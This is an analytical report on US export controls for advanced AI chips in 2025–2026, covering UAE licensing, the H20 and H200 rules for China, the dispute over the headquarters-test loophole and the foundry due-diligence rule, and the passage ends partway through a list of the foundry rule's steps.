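The final recipient and every end user in the UAE must be on the list, so an unlisted company can't avoid the requirement by having G42 take delivery for it. The headquarters test and the end-use controls still apply. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their status.

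Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally take part in license reviews, have no stated role in this decision.

Military goods and satellites bound for the UAE still need a license exception with its own conditions. AI chips need neither a license nor an exception when they go to listed recipients, which include the country's best-known AI company and most of the big American cloud providers. In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), Squire Patton Boggs objected to press reports that military goods, satellites and AI hardware were now license-free for the UAE. The firm argued that BIS had widened access to license exceptions without removing the underlying requirements, which is right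 for military goods and satellites but less helpful for AI chips because of the listed recipients' exemption.

### Restraint or bargaining tool?

The license requirement did restrain exports to the Gulf by letting BIS cap the number of chips, demand reports and make buyers wait. G42 waited six months and then received permission for far fewer chips than the press had reported in May. By contrast, a company selling to a locally owned data center in Malaysia in 2025 didn't need a license, so BIS had no license to attach security rules to.

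The US government probably also used licenses to get other things it wanted. O'Melveny had predicted in May 2025 that the administration might negotiate chip rules country by country, weighing trade and foreign policy as well as security. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, saw the November approvals in much the same way. In his 2026 memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, he called them a core part of "Compute Diplomacy", a policy that took shape around President Trump's visit to the Gulf.

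BIS's reasons for the July 2026 rule suggest the same. It cited the UAE's export control system and cooperation against smuggling, but also its help against Iran, its trade with the United States and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there. Karen Freifeld of Reuters likewise linked the rule to Washington's Iran strategy and to new revenue for American technology companies (Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

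BIS's promise of favorable review for MGX caused the most controversy. MGX had used a stablecoin, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family, issued the stablecoin (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the rule and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, including on whether it put national security at risk. The financial link does not prove that MGX got its treatment in return for the investment. Still, it is odd that BIS singled out one company, because its written policy had presumed approval for most UAE buyers since 2023, and a promise to MGX should have added little. BIS apparently thought the promise was worth making, which suggests that the written policy was a poor guide to how officials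 actually decided Gulf applications.

To judge how strict the licensing was, outsiders would need to know how many applications BIS refused, which conditions it imposed and whether it checked that buyers met them. The public record is mostly announcements of approvals, which may make the process look more permissive than it was. That record is consistent with the government using its discretion to slow and shape exports to the Gulf, but being willing to approve very large quantities once it had a political agreement.

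By July 2026, the restrictions had loosened for the main buyers in the UAE. BIS no longer had to approve each new sale to G42, though the April 2027 deadline still gave it some influence over the company. Saudi Arabia got no equivalent change. It stayed in Country Group D:4, and Humain still needed a license for any top-tier chips beyond those the Commerce Department had approved.

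## How strictly were licenses for China itself decided?

How strict a license requirement is depends on the policy for granting licenses, and for China that policy changed much more than the list of controlled chips did. From November 2023, BIS's default was to refuse applications to send top-tier data center chips there. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved about 880,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, though far fewer seem to have reached Chinese data centers.

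The US loosened its licensing policy for China through company-by-company decisions in 2025 and a short regulation in January 2026. Dropping the AI Diffusion Rule didn't cause the loosening, because that rule had kept the existing policy for China.

### The H20: restricted, then released for a fee

Nvidia mostly designed weaker chips for China that needed no license, instead of applying for licenses under a presumption of denial. The last of these chips was the H20.

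In April 2025, the government closed that route without changing the thresholds. BIS can require a license for a particular product by sending a company a letter, which binds only that company. Nvidia received such a letter for the H20, and AMD disclosed a similar requirement for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market. BIS didn't publish the terms, so the public learned them from the companies' disclosures to investors. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its bandwidth to other chips, or a combination of the two. The H20 was strong in both, and the 2023 thresholds were not based on either. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

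Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million.

The restriction held for about three months. In mid-July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licenses for the H20 would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare earths. Exporters still needed a license for the H20. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. President Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

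The payment was legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for license applications. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that it had received some licenses but that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. The amount turned out to be small. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so a 15% payment would be about $7.5 million.

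These terms are hard to reconcile with the reason given in April, because a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make an H20 any less useful in a Chinese supercomputer. The administration had probably decided that the risk was acceptable and that it could get something in return.

### The January 2026 rule

The H200 was a much bigger step, because its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20. In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. BIS put the policy into the EAR on January 15, 2026, when it published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* in the Federal Register (2026). The rule left the license requirement alone and changed how officials decide. They now review an application case by case if the chip has both:

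- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with all of its memory.

According to BIS's summary of the rule, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet conditions on volume, testing and customers too.

Exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States, measured in total processing performance (TPP). US shipments count from the date the chip first went on sale, so an older chip that sold well at home has a large allowance. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to US customers for domestic use, it could send 1 million to China and Macau. The limit applies to each product separately, and there is no ceiling on the total computing power that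 China can buy.

The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any US order for its advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for US users. This condition is hard to meet if read strictly, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses closely related processes for the H200 and the Blackwell generation. A new H200 for China could easily displace a Blackwell for an American buyer. BIS must have read the condition loosely, or accepted that Nvidia had stock or capacity to spare.

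**Testing.** Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States has to check every shipment there to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. It can test a sample from each batch. The lab can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip for China has to travel through the United States first. The government collects its 25% by charging a tariff when the chips enter the country, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It probably taxed the import to avoid the constitutional problem with taxing the export.

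Military, intelligence and weapons users and companies on the Entity List can't receive the chips or access them remotely. The exporter has to describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list any cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A cloud provider needs BIS's permission to give an undisclosed user the weights of a model trained on the chips.

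BIS promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of these certifications. It can check US sales figures and laboratory results fairly easily. It is harder to check who logs in to a data center in China, and for this the exporter mostly has to rely on what the buyer tells it.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for:

- chips that reach either technical limit;
- applications without the required certifications;
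- shipments to China from a third country, and transfers from one user to another inside China;
- shipments to the other D:5 countries;
- Chinese-owned buyers outside China.

### Does an H200 qualify?

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, but higher memory bandwidth, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Both figures are under the limits, and Nvidia had been selling the chip in the United States since 2024. BIS therefore reviews applications for H200s case by case if the exporter meets the other conditions, though it can still refuse them.

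A Blackwell-generation B200 fails on both measures, and either failure would be enough.

| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Policy for exports from the US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is less than 1% under the TPP limit, so BIS evidently drew the line just above it.

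Nvidia could slow a Blackwell chip down to meet the technical limits, as it did with earlier chips. A version with half the B200's speed and memory bandwidth would have a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, both under the limits. But the volume condition caps sales to China at 50% of US sales, so Nvidia couldn't sell a chip designed for China there until it had sold some to US customers. The condition is therefore a better defense against made-for-China chips than the 2022 and 2023 thresholds were.

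### What BIS approved and what arrived

BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish license records, giving the first detailed look at the results. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

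That is about 26% of the chips requested. Some applications may still have been pending, and more than one seller may have applied to supply the same customer, so the remaining 74% is not a refusal rate.

The approvals were large in absolute terms. If nearly all the chips were H200s or MI325Xs, they came to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, equivalent to about 390,000 B200s. That is more than 17 times the AI Diffusion Rule's basic country cap.

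The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), according to the Reuters report *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. He spoke of chips "sent" to these companies, but the records show approvals rather than shipments.

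The department replied that its rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. The approvals also don't appear to break the rule, because its military condition uses the EAR's definition of a military end user, not the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Still, the condition excludes fewer buyers than its wording suggests if BIS can approve sales to a company that the Pentagon considers a "Chinese military company."

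There are other reasons to doubt how careful the reviews were. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Mast's committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. That allegation doesn't establish that anyone diverted chips.

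Deliveries were slow. Reuters found in May 2026 that no H200s had been delivered, and on July 14 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of them, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first chips in August. Beijing let in only limited numbers to reduce reliance on US technology, and required the companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each.

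Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $25,000, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 11% of the roughly 880,000 that BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. If the quarter's sales had included all of those, Nvidia would have been charging about $4,000 a chip, so either it hadn't yet counted most of them as sold or the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed. The number in use on the mainland was probably much closer to 100,000 than to 880,000.

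On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. The licensing policy had not changed, and Kress gave no reason for the halt. The only hint came from the company's chair, Harvey Jones, who spoke of "national security dynamics" changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

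### The argument over controlled sales

Supporters of controlled sales want Chinese developers to keep using American chips and software. Lutnick argued in July 2025 for selling China enough to keep its developers dependent on American technology, while holding back the best chips. Sales also take revenue from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. BIS learns the names of the buyer and its foreseeable cloud customers when it licenses a sale, which it doesn't when someone smuggles a chip.

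The dependence argument holds only if Beijing cooperates. If the Chinese government allows American chips in only where domestic ones fall short, the H200s add to China's computing power without weakening Huawei much.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had a different concern, the president's freedom to bargain. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 to advance a bill that would restrict chip exports to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sacks endorsed a post, quoted by ArcaMax, arguing that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". This is a fair argument for keeping decisions with the president, but it doesn't show that selling H200s was a good use of that freedom.

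Opponents argue that China's AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. Mast warned at a January hearing that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to China, the Communist Party "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The expert witnesses also warned that more American chips could speed up China's AI and military programs, though they didn't think China was about to take the lead. In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that export controls had "strengthened America's advantage".

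Defenders of the January rule reply that it doesn't allow unrestricted sales. China can receive at most half as many of any chip as American buyers have received, and American buyers also get Blackwells, which are more than twice as fast. These limits protect the US lead in total computing power. They are less reassuring about military use, because the Chinese military needs only enough chips for its own projects, and the safeguards against that use depend heavily on what Chinese buyers report about themselves.

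## Did Chinese-owned companies outside China still need a license?

BIS says sellers still needed a license to supply top-tier AI chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere outside the United States throughout the year when it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But it didn't say so publicly until May 31, 2026. Until then, the only provision in the EAR that required such a license in places like Malaysia and Singapore was one that BIS had told its officials not to enforce. Some Trump administration officials concluded that Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in most of the world.

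### How the headquarters test worked

The 2022 chip controls applied to shipments to China, so a Chinese company could get around them by having a foreign subsidiary buy and run the chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the headquarters test in November 2023 to prevent this. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a law firm's summary from the time, lists it among the new measures against circumvention. The test covers a buyer if its headquarters or its ultimate parent company's headquarters is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's example in the rule was a Chinese "cloud or data server provider" operating abroad.

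Suppose a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia ordered servers containing Nvidia's B200 chips from a Taiwanese manufacturer. The chips put the servers in 4A090, and the foreign direct product rule brings them under US jurisdiction. Malaysia was in none of the three country groups in 2023, so the destination alone wouldn't trigger a license requirement. But the manufacturer would need a license because the buyer's ultimate parent is in China, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. If the buyer's ultimate parent were in Malaysia instead, the manufacturer could sell it the same servers without a license.

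The test added a license requirement only in countries not already on the license list, so the 2026 dispute was about countries like Malaysia, Singapore, Japan and Germany.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the restriction to apply to a company anywhere in the world. In April 2024, BIS corrected its limits on license exceptions so that they named companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, "wherever located". From January 2026, a Chinese company could get case-by-case review for H200s going to Shanghai, but faced a presumption of denial for the same chips going to its data center in Malaysia.

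The test had two weaknesses unrelated to the AI Diffusion Rule. One was that it depended on who received the chips. A Malaysian-owned operator could buy B200 servers without a license and rent them to the Chinese cloud company. BIS did not broadly restrict this kind of remote access until November 2026.

The term "ultimate parent company" was also unclear. Baker McKenzie recalled that exporters had asked in 2023 whether a company could have more than one, which matters for joint ventures. If a Chinese cloud company and a Malaysian telephone company each own half of a data center business, a seller needs a license if both count as ultimate parents. If only one can count, it isn't obvious which. BIS didn't settle the question in 2026, and Baker McKenzie thought it had arguably prolonged the debate by writing about "entities" that have "ultimate parent companies". The plural may mean nothing,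 since a sentence about several entities would naturally mention several parents.

BIS could have avoided the problem by setting an ownership percentage, as it does elsewhere in the same section of the EAR. The presumption of approval there for buyers based in the United States and favored countries excludes any that are majority-owned by a company from Macau or a D:5 country.

### Where the test stood in the EAR

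BIS originally put the test in section 744.23(a)(3)(i), according to both the 2023 rule text and BIS's 2026 guidance. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) incorrectly places it in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) from November 2023 onward. In 2023, section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) contained only the list of country groups.

In 2023, section 742.6 mentioned Chinese parent companies in its instructions for deciding license applications. Officials were to presume denial for Chinese-owned buyers in the listed countries. This did not create a license requirement in Malaysia, though it is easy to misread it that way.

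In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule began treating top-tier chips separately, replacing the test for them with the worldwide license requirement in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A). The eCFR's *Regional stability* page still had that paragraph in June 2026, under the title "Worldwide license requirement". The paragraph covered shipments "to or within any destination worldwide" and did not mention headquarters or parent companies.

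The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (section 744.23) still applied the old headquarters test to the weaker ".b" chips and to high-bandwidth memory. There was no good reason to think the bureau had stopped enforcing that part.

After the May 2025 announcement, an exporter who looked up the rules for a B200 would find nothing about Chinese-owned buyers in section 744.23, and would find a worldwide requirement in section 742.6 that BIS had apparently suspended. The answer for the Malaysian data center depended on which version of the rules the exporter applied:

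| Version of the rules | B200 servers for a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia | B200 servers for a Malaysian-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|
| EAR before the AI Diffusion Rule | License needed, under section 744.23 | No license needed |
| EAR as published from January 2025 | License needed, under section 742.6 | License or license exception needed |
| EAR as published, with the worldwide paragraph unenforced for all buyers outside the older country list | Requirement not enforced | Requirement not enforced |
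| BIS's guidance of May 2026 | License needed, under section 742.6 | Requirement not enforced |

The loophole exists only in the third row, where an exporter accepts that the AI Diffusion Rule removed top-tier chips from section 744.23 but ignores the paragraph that replaced the old provision. On that reading, the exporter would still need a license or a license exception to sell the Chinese-owned buyer an L40, a weaker data-center chip, but not to sell it a B200.

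### The memo and the Sunday guidance

For a year, this question mostly concerned export lawyers. GAO's decision of May 12, 2026 added to the confusion. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) thought the decision's practical effect was probably limited because GAO can't make BIS enforce anything.

On Friday, May 29, an unsigned memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. People outside the administration had written it, according to *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a Bloomberg report by Mackenzie Hawkins published a week later. They argued that the May 2025 announcement had removed the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in most countries. They said it had also undermined the foundry rule, which covers chip manufacturing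 and is a separate dispute. They wrote that the two loopholes together let Chinese companies get the best AI chips with effectively no US limits.

That was an exaggeration even if the legal argument was right. Sellers still needed licenses to ship the chips to China and the other listed countries, and BIS had separately restricted what Nvidia and AMD could sell to Chinese customers anywhere. But the memo alarmed people in the White House and Congress.

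BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday morning, by posting guidance. It said it had received questions about whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for top-tier chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside the listed countries, and wrote, "The answer is yes." Freifeld and Potkin reported that day that a spokesperson had told Reuters BIS was only clarifying requirements "that have been in place since 2023". Lawyers also saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026).

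Even after the guidance, administration officials disagreed about whether earlier shipments had been legal. A BIS official told Bloomberg the loophole had never existed, and that any company that shipped AI chips to a Chinese firm without a license before that Sunday had broken the law. Other officials believed BIS's decisions in May 2025 had made such shipments legal until the guidance came out. Officials were also trying to find out whether companies had used the disputed loophole to send Blackwells to Chinese firms in places like Singapore and Malaysia.

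The memo's most contentious claim was that in spring 2026, BIS had given a company a "written advisory opinion" confirming that it needed no license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The memo provided no evidence. The BIS official called the claim false, but gave a weaker denial when Bloomberg asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, replying that the agency was reviewing its records. If such a letter exists, it would seriously damage BIS's claim that its position never changed, and the company that received it would have a good defense.

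Members of Congress from both parties responded as if something had gone wrong. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised BIS for acting to "close this loophole". On June 2, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticized the administration for policies that "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced American chips to reach Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry repeated its opposition to US chip controls.

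### Had the requirement lapsed?

BIS argues that the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers began in November 2023 and that the non-enforcement policy was aimed at what the AI Diffusion Rule had added. The wording of the May 2025 announcement gives this some support. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and its license and compliance requirements "that are effective on May 15, 2025". The worldwide requirement would have started to bind exporters on that date, by which time the headquarters test had already applied to them for eighteen months.

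Other evidence supports BIS's reading. In April, before the dispute became public, BIS issued a rule about deadlines for chipmakers that cited section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) as a license requirement for top-tier chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). BIS evidently considered at least part of that paragraph still in force, although the rule did not mention the headquarters test. Some companies had also kept applying for licenses, including to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. And on the day BIS announced the non-enforcement policy, it warned companies about helping Chinese firms train AI models on American chips. It would have been strange for BIS to let those firms buy the chips without a license at the same time.

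Exporters who thought the requirement had lapsed could point to the same announcement. BIS had told its officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, without mentioning an exception for Chinese-owned buyers. The worldwide paragraph was part of that rule and did not distinguish Chinese-owned data centers from Malaysian-owned ones. Companies selling to Malaysian-owned data centers relied on BIS's promise not to enforce the paragraph, and BIS never suggested that they were wrong to. An exporter selling to a Chinese-owned data center could reasonably argue that the promise covered its sale too.

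BIS also could not easily reply that the 2023 provision had come back into force, because agencies normally need to publish a regulation to restore text they have deleted, and BIS hadn't published one. That may be why it relied on the worldwide paragraph in its guidance.

BIS also had plenty of time to prevent the misunderstanding, since industry representatives warned it about the confusion in June 2025. According to Hawkins, most people understood that BIS would keep enforcing the controls on the older list of countries, but BIS said nothing about customers elsewhere. The administration twice drafted replacement rules that would have settled the matter but issued neither.

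Critics such as Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, were more concerned with what Chinese companies had been able to buy. McGuire wrote on the day of the guidance that the loophole had let their overseas subsidiaries get Blackwell chips without a license, and that they "have been buying these chips, very likely at scale". This criticism is reasonable even if BIS is right about the law, because a license requirement only works if sellers know they have to apply, and BIS left that unclear for a year. A company that wanted to sell to a Chinese subsidiary without a license had a plausible legal argument and little sign that BIS disagreed.

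The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* also describes the episode as uneven enforcement of an existing rule. That description is fair if companies sold chips without licenses and BIS did nothing. One industry source gave Reuters an estimate in the hundreds of thousands of chips, but Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had taken place.

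Nvidia was unlikely to sell directly to these companies. A company official told Reuters that BIS had sent Nvidia a letter that clearly required a license for these shipments, so the guidance changed nothing for it. But data centers typically buy machines that server makers build with Nvidia's chips, and the legal argument for the loophole applied to those server makers. A Taiwanese server maker without such a letter could have concluded from the May 2025 announcement that it was free to sell.

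An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed the loophole as a "social media story" and told Bloomberg that the company's partners had always acted as though it did not exist. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also had some power to make its partners act that way, because server makers depend on it for chips. Another Nvidia official acknowledged knowing of the legal argument, so it was not simply made up for the memo.

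BIS has the better argument about the law. The worldwide paragraph was in the EAR throughout, and it required a license for the sale to the Chinese-owned data center. At most, the May 2025 announcement could have stopped BIS from enforcing that paragraph, so calling the sales "legal" goes too far even on the exporters' reading. It also seems unlikely that BIS meant to make it easier for Chinese subsidiaries to buy B200s than L40s.

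The exporters' best argument is that BIS created the uncertainty, knew about it, and took a year to resolve it, while even officials in its own administration disagreed on the answer. That wouldn't make an unlicensed sale lawful, but fairness would be a good reason not to punish a company that had made one in good faith.

### Chips already in data centers

If BIS was right that the requirement had always applied, any chips sold to Chinese-owned companies without a license were illegal exports. Under General Prohibition 10, a data center operator in Singapore that knew about the violation might then have had to switch off its servers, and the company that maintained them might have had to stop work.

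BIS avoided this with one sentence in the guidance. It said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips if their activities otherwise complied with the EAR. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* takes this to mean that these activities would not violate General Prohibition 10. Baker McKenzie was more hesitant, writing that the sentence "seems to provide relief".

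There are several reasons not to rely on it too heavily:

- BIS did not define a "bona fide operator". Baker McKenzie thought that the term could cover several kinds of company involved in running a data center, and BIS did not exclude Chinese-owned ones.
- The sentence covers fewer activities than General Prohibition 10, which also forbids selling, transferring, buying and financing the goods. An operator that wanted to resell its servers, or borrow against them, had no clear protection.
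- BIS can withdraw the relief at any time, and gave no schedule for further guidance.
- Operators still have to follow the rest of the EAR. Baker McKenzie advised them to keep checking their obligations as they took on clients or added capacity, including under BIS's 2025 statement on AI training.

BIS did not explain why it let the chips stay in use. It may have wanted to avoid disrupting data centers in friendly countries, or recognized that its own announcement had caused some of the confusion. The guidance could prevent further unlicensed sales, but it let Chinese companies keep the computing power they had already obtained, which would have dissatisfied anyone who shared McGuire's worry about sales "at scale."

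### Liability for earlier sales

BIS offered sellers no similar relief. It referred them to section 764.5 of the EAR, which explains how companies can report their own violations to BIS, usually in the hope of a lower penalty. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* suggests that this reference may signal closer attention from enforcement officials, and advises companies to review their recent sales. Crowell & Moring told clients with possible past violations to consider whether to report them.

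A server maker that had sold Blackwells to a Chinese subsidiary in late 2025 could report the sale to BIS, even though some of the administration's own officials considered such sales legal. Or it could stay quiet and hope that BIS didn't bring a case before the five-year limit expired in late 2030. Good faith would matter a great deal in a criminal case, because a conviction for an export violation requires proof that the company acted willfully. It would help less in a civil case, where BIS does not always have to prove intent.

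What BIS would have to prove depends on which section of the EAR applies. Under section 744.23, a seller needed a license only if it had "knowledge" that the chips were for a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes deliberately ignoring warning signs, but a seller who had been thoroughly deceived about a buyer's ownership would not have violated the provision. Section 742.6 has no knowledge requirement. Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could now penalize a company for selling top-tier chips to a Chinese-owned buyer even if the seller didn't know who owned the buyer.

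Not all lawyers described the change this way. Baker McKenzie called the result a "snapback" to the 2023 requirement and wrote that the May 2025 announcement had effectively restored the old end-user control. That would suggest the knowledge condition had returned too. But BIS's guidance cited section 742.6, which supports Hogan Lovells's reading.

BIS justified enforcing the license requirement by arguing that it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, but only part of it was. Sellers already needed a license to sell knowingly to a Chinese-owned company. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to sellers who didn't know the buyer was Chinese-owned. If BIS penalized a seller whom a front company had deceived in 2025, it would be enforcing something that the rule had added, which it had promised not to do.

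In practice, sellers making new sales had to find out who ultimately owned a buyer before shipping top-tier chips, even to a country where sales otherwise needed no license. Rosenbaum and Levitt cautioned exporters and resellers against treating the non-enforcement policy as a "blanket safe harbor".

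## What did the January 2025 foundry rule still require of chipmakers?

A Chinese company that can't buy finished AI chips can try to have its own designs made by a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. BIS wrote the foundry rule to stop this. Foundries such as TSMC must treat almost every advanced processor they make as a controlled data-center AI chip until a party that BIS trusts has vouched for it. The rule stayed in force after the May 2025 announcement, but BIS had stopped enforcing the underlying license requirement in much of the world.

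### What a foundry can't see

A foundry knows how large a die is and which manufacturing process it uses, but often not what the die is for. In the preamble to the rule, BIS (2025) noted that contracts can prohibit foundries from analyzing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. Many foundries also send the dies to an OSAT, a company that packages and tests chips for others. A customer could order fairly modest dies from a foundry, then have an OSAT combine several with high-bandwidth memory to make an AI accelerator.

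BIS's 2023 warning sign was an order for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control thresholds. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and more than three times the threshold total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, so a chip with the same performance per transistor would reach the threshold with about 24 billion.

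### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Huawei was on the Entity List, and TSMC was not allowed to make such chips for it. The order had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose chip closely resembled Huawei's. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied links to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

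There are two main estimates of how many dies Huawei got:

- Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.
- SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the number at over 2.9 million, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Its analyst Dylan Patel said that Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, according to a press report reposted on SemiWiki.

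Patel's two figures are consistent. At an assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. Epoch AI, a research group, says each logic die in Huawei's later 910C is about 665 square millimeters, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. That makes 4 million dies, of which 2.9 million would be usable if about 28% were defective. This doesn't confirm either figure, since both come from Patel. But the officials' number was a minimum, so the best estimate is between 2 and 3 million, probably nearer 3.

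SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The 2.9 million dies would have covered both years even if every processor had needed two, as the 910C does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, to depend much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also gave this case as the reason for the new rule. BIS didn't name Sophgo in its explanation, but wrote that the risk of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical".

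### How the rule works

BIS published the rule on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. A company goes through these steps before it ships a chip or hands it to another company:

1. **Is the company a foundry or an OSAT?** The rule doesn't apply to anyone else.
2. **Is the chip covered?** It is if it is a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors. That includes nearly all recent phone and computer processors.
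3. **What must the company presume?** It must presume that the chip is in 3A090.a, the top tier, and that its designer made or marketed it for data centers.
4. **Can the company overcome the presumption?** There are three routes, described below.
5. **If it can't, is a license required?** The company has to follow every license requirement that applies to a 3A090.a chip.

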